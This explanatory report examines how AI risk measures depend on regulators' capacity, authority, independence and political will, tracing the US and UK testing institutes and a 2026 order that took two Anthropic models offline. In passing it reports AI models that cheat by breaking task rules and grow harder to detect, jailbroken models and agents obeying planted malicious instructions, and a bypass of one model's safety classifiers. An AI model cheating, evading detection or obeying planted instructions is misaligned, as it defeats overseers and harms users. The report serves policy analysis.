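# How AI risk measures depend on working regulators and political will

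## What AI risk measures ask of a government

AI governance is the set of laws, public institutions and company practices meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The gravest risks under discussion are AI assistance with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and AI systems that humans can no longer control. Legislators, researchers and the developers themselves have proposed many measures against these risks, and most include at least one step that only a state can take. For example, a company can test its own model, but it cannot compel a rival to disclose an accident or take a product off the market.

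Proposals tend to say little about the step where a government has to act. A plan in which the regulator "then halts the release" depends on a regulator that can recognise a dangerous model, has the power to stop it and is free to report what it found. It also depends on a government that is willing to accept the consequences. Whether governments meet these conditions varies between countries and from year to year.

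### The families of measure

Published safety plans are the lightest measure. A developer publishes a plan for testing for severe risks and responding to them, then later reports on how it followed the plan. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, includes duties of this kind and backs them with penalties. The government needs, at least, someone to receive and check the documents. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, critiques an OpenAI proposal with the same title. It explains that if a company writes the plan and the report and chooses what to black out, a public body also has to hold the full version and rule on disputed redactions, because otherwise nobody outside the company can tell whether the report is complete.

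Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the government about accidents, dangerous model behaviour or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The state has to define an incident, set a deadline, decide who receives the reports and act on them. The definition alone can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure in 2022, but Khan points out that the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Reporting can also miss incidents involving models whose weights are online for anyone to download, because the developer cannot see what happens to the weights afterwards.

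Testing before release requires a public body to obtain the model, check it for dangerous abilities and form its own judgement. Licensing also makes release unlawful until the agency approves it, so the agency must reach a decision and be able to defend it in court. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a similar system, patterned on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail testing.

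Compute tracking covers the specialised chips used in large numbers to train frontier models. A state can count these chips, inspect them and refuse to export them. Khan regards export control as one of the readiest tools because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already runs it and needs no new standard to do so. To enforce a shutdown order on a model already in use, officials have to identify the right model, serve the order and confirm that the company has obeyed, perhaps within days. Treaties require each government to do much of this at home and then check that the others are doing it too. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists independent verification, continuous compliance review and cross-border notification among the capacities that catastrophic risks call for.

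### Four conditions

To take any of these steps when a warning arrives, a public body needs technical capacity, legal authority, independence and political will. The four are easy to confuse because a well-functioning regulator has them all, so a hypothetical case helps to distinguish them. Suppose a developer is a week away from releasing a model that, with the right prompting, gives a novice effective help with a dangerous pathogen.

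Technical capacity means the staff, money, computing power and model access that a public body needs to judge a model for itself. Suppose an agency has full power to stop a release and a minister eager to use it, but only two biologists and the same chat window that customers will get. The biologists ask the obvious questions, the model refuses to answer them, and the agency clears the release. The agency had the legal power and political support it needed, but not the means to judge the model. Even rich governments find this condition hard to meet. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for federal testing on the ground that no American state can fully match the expertise, resources and access it takes. Companies have trouble too. *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest firms respond to AI risks, quotes Microsoft on the "numerous limitations"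 of current evaluations.

Legal authority is the power under law to demand information, order changes, impose fines or stop a release. Suppose an agency without this authority tests a model that the developer lent voluntarily, and its biologists find a prompt that draws out dangerous information. The agency can send the developer a memo, but if the developer disagrees, it can release the model on schedule even if the agency is right.

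Independence is an agency's freedom to reach and publish findings that the politicians overseeing it or the companies dislike. Suppose an agency finds that an AI system poses a severe risk, and the head of government has the power and the will to stop its release. But the agency reports through a department that is trying to persuade the developer to build a new data centre. The department changes "severe" to "manageable", and the head of government doesn't stop the release because he or she never sees the first draft.

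Political will is the readiness of those in power to use their authority and accept the consequences. Without it, an official may leave an order against a developer unsigned, even after the finding behind it is public, because the developer has hinted at moving jobs abroad and an election is a month away.

### A mandatory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the blueprint that Khan examines, appeared in early June 2026 and proposes a federal law built around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing institute inside the US Commerce Department. Congress would make CAISI permanent and fund it. Developers would have to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release, but only once the institute had enough expertise and capacity. CAISI would examine what each model can do, how well its safeguards work and what risk remains,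 and would recommend changes.

The blueprint expressly gives CAISI no say over whether a model is released. The developer decides, and must publish the findings together with its response. The law would also set a time limit for the evaluation, and if CAISI overran it for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could deploy "without penalty".

Under this procedure, a model ships if CAISI finishes in time and finds little. If CAISI finds something alarming, the model may still ship, and the developer has to explain itself publicly. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* (thezvi) includes the view of one commentator, who found it unclear what should happen when a test suggests that a model is too dangerous to deploy. If CAISI does not finish in time, the model ships with no completed findings to publish.

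If CAISI can complete K evaluations before the deadline and developers submit N models in the same period, the government will have examined a share K/N of the models by the time they reach the public, or all of them if K exceeds N. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each submits two models in a busy quarter and CAISI has enough staff to finish four evaluations. Developers could then lawfully release six of the ten models unexamined. If they doubled their pace, the share examined would fall from 40% to 20% with no change in the law. This is why Khan says the gate binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity. The gate also weakens at the worst time, during a rush of releases, because that is when CAISI falls behind.

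Khan doubts that the capacity will be easy to build. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for the institute. The main difficulties would be hiring specialists whom industry also wants and building classified computing facilities.

OpenAI's design has a case in its favor. It avoids placing a single government censor between a company and the public, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim, and for most harms public disclosure and later liability may be enough. It is poorly suited to catastrophes, because a lawsuit cannot undo an engineered outbreak. Khan offers two repairs: matching the institute's funding to its workload, or changing what happens when the deadline passes, for instance by replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. The extension seems more durable, because a later Congress can quickly cut a budget, while a default written into statute stays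 until there are enough votes to remove it.

The blueprint also makes it harder for CAISI to stay independent, because CAISI would design its test methods with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply. Two of the scheme's central risks, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI systems speeding up the development of AI), have no accepted measure yet, so whoever writes the benchmark decides in practice what counts as dangerous. This could allow regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry at the public's expense. Khan concedes that some company input is unavoidable because the companies hold the knowledge, but wants published methods, outside validation and a public body with the final say on the text.

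Under Anthropic's proposal, a model stays off the market until the agency approves it, whereas under OpenAI's scheme it can be released if the agency does not respond. An understaffed licensing agency would therefore cause delays instead of untested releases, and companies would complain about the delays to ministers and legislators. The agency would still lack capacity, but the outcome would depend on whether those politicians had the will to withstand the complaints.

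### Multiplying the conditions

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four conditions holds with probability 0.8 when a given warning arrives, and that they are independent, so that knowing whether one holds doesn't help predict the others. The probability that all four hold is then 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. A government that looks fairly dependable on each condition would therefore fail to act more often than it acts. Making one condition certain would raise the overall probability only to 0.51, and reaching 0.8 would require each condition to hold with a probability of about 0.95. On these numbers, a rule that would halve a risk if the state carried it out would reduce that risk by only about a fifth on average.

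The result depends heavily on the assumption that the four conditions are statistically independent. Without it, the formula multiplies the probability of capacity by the probability of authority given capacity, then by that of independence given both, then by that of political will given the other three. If each condition still has a probability of 0.8 on its own, the probability that all four hold can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8. It is 0.8 if the conditions always hold or fail together, and 0.2 if no two ever fail at once, because each failure then rules out a different fifth of the cases.

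In real governments, the four conditions are probably linked in ways that both raise and lower the 0.41 figure. A government that takes AI seriously is likely to fund its institute, pass the laws and back the results, which raises the figure. But an institute that gains expertise by hiring from frontier developers, which Khan considers close to unavoidable, loses some independence from them, and there is more reason to pressure an agency that has real power. A crisis can change all four conditions within days. Not every measure needs all four in full strength. For example, filing a safety plan takes much less political will than withdrawing a product that millions of people use. The 0.41 is a reason to ask about each condition separately, but it has no value as a forecast.

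### Whether governments respond

People who study AI risk disagree about how well regulators work and, above all, about how much political will exists. Some earlier writers expected very little political will. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the subject, argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no event after which everyone would know it was time to act and know that others knew it too. In a scenario Marius Hobbhahn published in 2022, AI systems caused deaths and costly damage, but the public forgot each episode within days, as it forgets an oil spill.

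In late 2023, Matthew Barnett argued against what he called the "assumption of an inattentive humanity". He said risk arguments had pictured AI as staying in the background until it was suddenly overwhelming, which would give nobody a reason to regulate it. He expected AI's abilities to grow visibly over years, leaving time to study failures in weaker models. He also argued that people think ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally worry about being killed by machines. As evidence, he pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, the British AI safety summit and hearings in Congress, all of which came while AI had done little harm. Barnett gave a 60 to 90% chance that American rules adopted before 2035 would include sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He worried more about hasty, badly designed law than about no law, and recommended that people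 concerned about AI work on the quality of regulation.

Barnett has been largely right about political attention. In one week of June 2026, according to Khan, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, a bipartisan draft bill appeared in the House, and OpenAI released its blueprint. But attention falls short of the four conditions. The 2026 order relied on voluntary testing before release, and President Trump revoked Biden's order, the first item in Barnett's evidence, in January 2025.

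Federal AI documents also tend to mention risks without addressing them in detail. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 such documents, enacted and proposed, from January 2020 to January 2026, and counted how many mention each of 24 risks and how many of those describe concrete measures. Most of the documents that mention a risk give it no more than a few sentences, and for nearly every risk, fewer than half meet the study's standard of good coverage. This suggests that counting bills and orders overstates what they would do. It does not prove that any risk goes ungoverned, because the collection leaves out most general laws that also bind AI companies, and an AI model classified the documents after a trial on six documents.

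### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify the danger of poor governance. The study used the Delphi method, in which panelists answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

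Experts rated only those of the 24 risks they claimed to know. For each, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once for business as usual and once for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". More experts claimed to know about governance failure (155) than about any other risk except lack of transparency. The study defines governance failure as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI development.

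Under business as usual, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 16.6% (95% interval 12.0 to 21.6) for competitive dynamics, the study's term for an AI race that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems. The panel put the chance at 14% for governance failure, a figure that PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* also reports.

The panellists behind these figures were specialists in AI risk without a record as forecasters, and many had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The figures also include events far short of mass death, because the threshold for catastrophe includes financial losses. Governance failure does most of its damage through other risks on the list, so adding its 14% to theirs would count the same disaster twice. One expert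 who gave a 40% chance of catastrophe did so because they saw governance failure as a direct cause of racing and unsafe deployment.

The difference between the two scenarios is more useful here than either figure alone, because it shows roughly how much the panel thought moderate action by governments and companies together would reduce the risk. With pragmatic efforts, the panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous AI capabilities and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics. Nobody asked the panel how likely such action was, so the study cannot settle the argument between Barnett and the pessimists.

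The experts assigned the most responsibility for nearly every risk to the developers of general-purpose AI and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Saeri and colleagues warn that developers' restraint and public oversight could weaken together. Competition puts a cautious developer at a disadvantage, and a developer under that pressure has reason to lobby for weaker rules. If the warning is right, public oversight is most likely to weaken when companies are also showing less restraint.

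## The American and British AI testing institutes

In late 2023 the American and British governments each announced an institute to test frontier models. Three years later both still test models, but neither can block a release. The British institute has grown, and ministers cite its warnings in public. The American one has been renamed twice, had three heads between April and July 2026 (one of them acting) and no longer publishes its assessments.

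### The American institute from 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its strongest provision required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report the training run and the results of its safety tests to the Commerce Department. The provision relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

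The order also set priorities for a new US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department placed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda letting the institute test their models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The government was starting to build technical capacity and had a narrow legal authority to demand information, but the memoranda were not legally binding, so testing still depended on the companies' consent.

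Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the reporting duty and the legal authority that the order had created. The institute survived because NIST has its own statute and budget. Its testing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic also survived, because they were based on the memoranda and the companies did not want to end them.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The renaming mainly affected political will. The administration wanted the institute to help American companies compete and to look for threats in foreign models, and had little interest in restraining developers at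 home. Much of the technical work continued, including voluntary testing agreements and evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks.

Later that year, the renamed institute published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which describes tests of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak (a prompting trick that gets round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

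This substantial work is good evidence of CAISI's technical capacity, but it doesn't show that CAISI is independent. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to publish evaluations of Chinese models, and Lutnick used the release to announce that "American AI dominates". An alarming finding about an American model that the administration wanted on the market would have been a harder test of independence.

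### The upheavals of 2026

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which attributes the decision partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked at Anthropic. A director who came from one developer has a conflict of interest when he tests that company's models and its rivals'. If this worried the government, it could have asked him to stand aside from certain evaluations, or hired someone else to begin with. Removing him within days damaged the institute's independence, because his successor knew that the job depended on the White House's view of particular companies.

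The technical staff stayed, including Paul Christiano, who heads AI safety at CAISI and formerly led alignment work at OpenAI. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, took over as director.

In May CAISI took down an announcement that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, carried by the Hindustan Times, cites unnamed sources for these instructions. The sources also said CAISI was still evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

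There is a security case for some secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer systems could help an attacker. But the halt covered all of CAISI's model assessments and lasted beyond the weeks after the order. It also took away CAISI's main influence over developers, because the institute cannot block a release but can embarrass a company by publishing its findings. Publication also lets outside researchers check the work for mistakes. Without it, an alarming result goes only to officials, who may do nothing with it. That same month, CAISI had only a marginal part in the decision to take two Anthropic models offline.

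Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By October the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a September order that required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order exempted wording fixed by statute, but this didn't cover the institute's name because no statute mentioned the institute.

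Around the same time, the White House became more directly involved in running CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the institute six months earlier. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) cited two unnamed former officials who said the institute's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

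The Associated Press quotes critics who fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry, but it describes no case in which that happened. The informal reporting line is itself a problem because it may leave no record of an institute being overruled, whereas a department's formal decision would leave one that Congress could demand. Without a record, outsiders would struggle to tell whether an institute found nothing or kept quiet on request.

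### A budget stuck below its ceiling

Congress gave the institute $10 million in each of fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. It also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which is meant for upgrading federal computer systems. Together these come to about $15 million for 2026. The loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it runs out.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026 to write the American institute into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. The bill would authorise spending of up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Congress would have to provide the money through separate appropriations bills, and could provide less or nothing.

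Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. According to Transformer, however, a procedural rule stops a bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. CAISI's ceiling was $20 million, and the bill already gave it that much. If the sponsors adopted the higher figure, a procedural objection could block the whole bill. The Science Committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favoured more money but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill".

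Accounts differ on what happened to the larger sum. Transformer reports that the rule stopped the funding amendments before anyone formally introduced them, but Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) says that Obernolte offered his amendment and then withdrew it. Roll Call's version is more specific and quotes what he said at the time. In both accounts, the committee never voted on the $100 million.

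Hardly anyone involved opposed the increase. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the amendment. At a hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that CAISI needed more resources, and Obernolte repeated that the right figure was probably "closer to $100 million a year". This support was not enough, because the members who wanted the money did not control the ceiling. Obernolte also had no detailed estimate behind his number and admitted that nobody could yet say exactly what the institute needed, which made it harder to argue for the money over other spending.

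The institute also has difficulty hiring. Kratsios, like Khan, pointed to competition from private employers. The bill would let the institute hire up to 15 experts outside normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the limit of 15, but withdrew that too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do roughly what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better". OpenAI's blueprint, which sets a deadline for each evaluation, would require far more than that.

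### The British institute's advantages

The UK AI Security Institute, originally the AI Safety Institute, has a much larger budget than its American counterpart. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Transformer also counts half of the loan, which brings the American total to $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times the funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million a year.

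Official figures confirm that the British institute has more funding than the American one, but not how much more. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the British institute but gave no period for the sum. Even if the Treasury spread it over five years, the increase alone would be £24 million a year, more than H.R. 9363 would authorise for the entire American institute.

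Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. The difference shows in what the companies publish. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This comparison probably understates CAISI's work, since companies choose what to include and some American findings may be classified. Still, the British institute evidently examines these models closely enough to find faults that their developers consider worth reporting.

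The institute also publishes its own research. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the institute's research on models that "cheat" by breaking the rules of a task. The research suggests that this cheating may become harder to detect as models improve.

The British institute's influence comes partly from its staff's ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. That influence showed in 10 Downing Street's statement of 1 December 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Prime Minister Andy Burnham cited conversations with the institute when he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He asked the institute to publish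 its briefing letter to him and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

The British institute's weak point is that it depends on voluntary agreements with companies, most of them American, for access to models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure. The institute kept its funding and staff, but for a time it could not do its central job of testing on the newest models. The administration reversed the policy in October after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and the institute resumed testing with models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV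 Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### The missing British law

The British institute has no power to demand a model, order a fix or delay a release. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised to change part of this. In its first King's Speech, the list of laws a government plans to introduce, it said it would seek to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models". Ministers were due to have a draft bill ready by the end of 2024, but none appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*.

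Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report from June 2025, says that Britain's original, narrow bill would have required companies to submit their models to the institute for testing. The government postponed it to align with the Trump administration, fearing that it would deter investment. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, instead promised a "comprehensive" bill in the next session that would also deal with copyright. This tied a fairly simple testing requirement to a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries.

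By September 2026, the British government, under a new prime minister, still had no AI bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour backbencher, introduced one to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI able to overpower or evade the authorities meant to control it. But it was unlikely to pass, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, because bills without government backing rarely become law.

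Ministers have left open the option of binding rules. Narayan said in August that these could follow if voluntary testing stopped protecting the public, and in October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, responded in the ITPro article *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Downing Street's December statement commits the government to passing a cyber security bill with reporting duties for essential services, but mentions no bill on frontier AI.

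The access dispute makes the delay look more harmful. A legal duty to submit models might have put OpenAI and Anthropic in an awkward position, with the British government demanding what the US government had told them to withhold. But Britain could have made access to its market depend on compliance. Without a statute, it had to rely on persuasion. This worked, but the government could not have enforced its request if the companies had refused.

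### What makes a policy last

Executive Order 14110 lasted less than 15 months. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Repealing a statute normally takes majorities in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have an independent one-in-two chance of opposing a policy. An executive order would then be revoked half the time, and a statute would be repealed one time in eight. The real difference is smaller, because one party often wins all three at once, as the Republicans did in 2024. But repeal also takes floor time, and a Senate minority can usually block it.

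A law can also lose its effect without being repealed. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happened to major American reforms after they passed. He argues that the most fragile reforms are those that serve a broad public at the expense of a few well-organised groups. The public loses interest after the vote, while the groups keep their lobbyists and contacts in Congress. A reform tends to last if it breaks up the institutions behind the old policy and leads people to invest in the new one, so that reversing it would cost them money.

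Airline deregulation is one of his successes. Congress passed it in 1978 and later abolished the board that had set fares and routes. Airlines rebuilt their networks around the new freedom, and soon no agency remained to restore the old system and little of the industry was suited to it. The tax reform of 1986 fared worse. It closed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but the congressional committees that had created the breaks kept their powers, and the lobbyists who had sought them stayed in business. Later Congresses added new breaks and raised rates again.

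On Patashnik's account, the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 was easy to revoke. Its benefits were spread across the public, only a few companies had to comply, and it was too new for anyone to have built a business around it. The institute was in a stronger position because it gives developers a single point of contact in Washington and government testers with expertise on national security threats. When the White House curtailed CAISI's public work in June 2026, companies including OpenAI argued for preserving it.

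This support affects what kind of institute survives. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) keeps testing voluntary and denies the director any "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". Without a company's consent, the institute could not publish information the company had supplied, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These terms make it easier for developers to cooperate and help explain a unanimous vote, but Congress would be making permanent an institute with no legal authority to act on its own warnings. A bill that let the institute block releases would have had more opponents, who would have tried to weaken it even after it passed.

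The bill would protect the institute's existence better than its independence. The director "may" publish evaluations under the bill but doesn't have to, so a White House that controlled the director could legally stop publication again. The bill sets no fixed term for the director and no limit on dismissal. The section would also expire after five years unless Congress renewed it.

The British case suggests that an institute does not always need a statute to survive a change of government. The British institute has no law of its own, but Labour kept it after winning power from the Conservatives, who had created it, and two Labour prime ministers have supported it. Its money and specialist staff made it useful to each government, and it would have been slow to rebuild. However, it has not yet faced a government hostile to its work, and a prime minister could close it without a vote in Parliament.

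### The case for closeness to the White House

Some people argue that the American institute's move towards the White House could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding, the Associated Press reports. The events of 2026 lend this some support. Transformer's account of the decision on Anthropic's models features many advisers and cabinet members with access to the president, while CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. Trump has since given national security officials leading roles in a new Super Intelligence Force, and reports from an institute outside that circle may go unread. Kratsios, one of the two officials to whom CAISI's senior staff would report, has already told Congress that the institute needs more resources.

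Britain offers a precedent for close ties between a testing institute and political leaders, since Leung both advises the prime minister and helps run the British institute. That institute still publishes, and Burnham asked it to release its warning. But the warning supported an international agreement he wanted, so his request is weaker evidence of the institute's independence than it may seem. A better test would be whether it could publish a finding that embarrassed him. In the United States, the people offering the institute closer ties include Cairncross, who told it to stop publishing.

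The promised money is also uncertain. The White House can request a larger budget, but Congress has to provide it, and the $20 million ceiling came from a House committee. In the meantime, moving three senior officials out of a small institute could reduce its capacity to test models.

H.R. 9363 would give the institute a more formal connection to the White House. The director would have a place in any White House interagency process on AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The institute would stay inside NIST and follow its review procedures for publications. This would let the institute inform the White House without putting the president's advisers in charge of it. But the commerce secretary, who invited those advisers to help run the institute, would still appoint the director.

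## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By 10 pm the company had switched both off for every customer. No American statute lets an agency recall an AI model, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export control law, which Congress wrote for goods, software and technical data.

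### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much heavier safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests.

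Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of Anthropic's rivals.

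The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Lutnick's letter then required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, with civil and criminal penalties for disobeying. The requirement exempted lawful permanent residents but covered many of Anthropic's own employees.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could comply only by shutting everyone out. Lutnick apparently intended a full shutdown. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a call that night that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick confirmed that this was the goal.

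### How using a model became an export

American export regulations cover physical goods and "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in California who shows controlled blueprints to a foreign colleague in the same office has exported them.

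The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

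To apply these rules to Fable, the department had to treat the model as technology and a foreigner's use of it as a release of that technology. The second step is the doubtful one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its answers and access to the running model. The weights fit export law best, but they stay on the company's servers, so controlling them would affect foreign employees but not ordinary users. It might also lock out researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Some answers could count as technology if they helped someone build a tool for cyberattacks, but this would not obviously justify banning all the others.

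That leaves access, which export controls have not traditionally covered. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law fell short. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. Someone who sends Fable a question sees the reply but not the weights or the code.

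The government's best answer is probably that access would gradually give away the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. But the deemed export rule exempts software in compiled, machine-readable form, even though a patient programmer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. Lutnick also cited a regulation aimed at military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country.

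No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued on 23 June to have it struck down (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once the restrictions ended. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He may well be right, but the order still worked. Anthropic would have risked prosecution by ignoring it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a weak legal power can stop a model for a few weeks if the company would rather negotiate than sue.

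### The warning and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who remained close to the administration, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Sacks, Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and officials reluctantly turned to export controls.

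Anthropic called the findings minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few simple software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

Published after 18 days of talks, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case Fable also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. But every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

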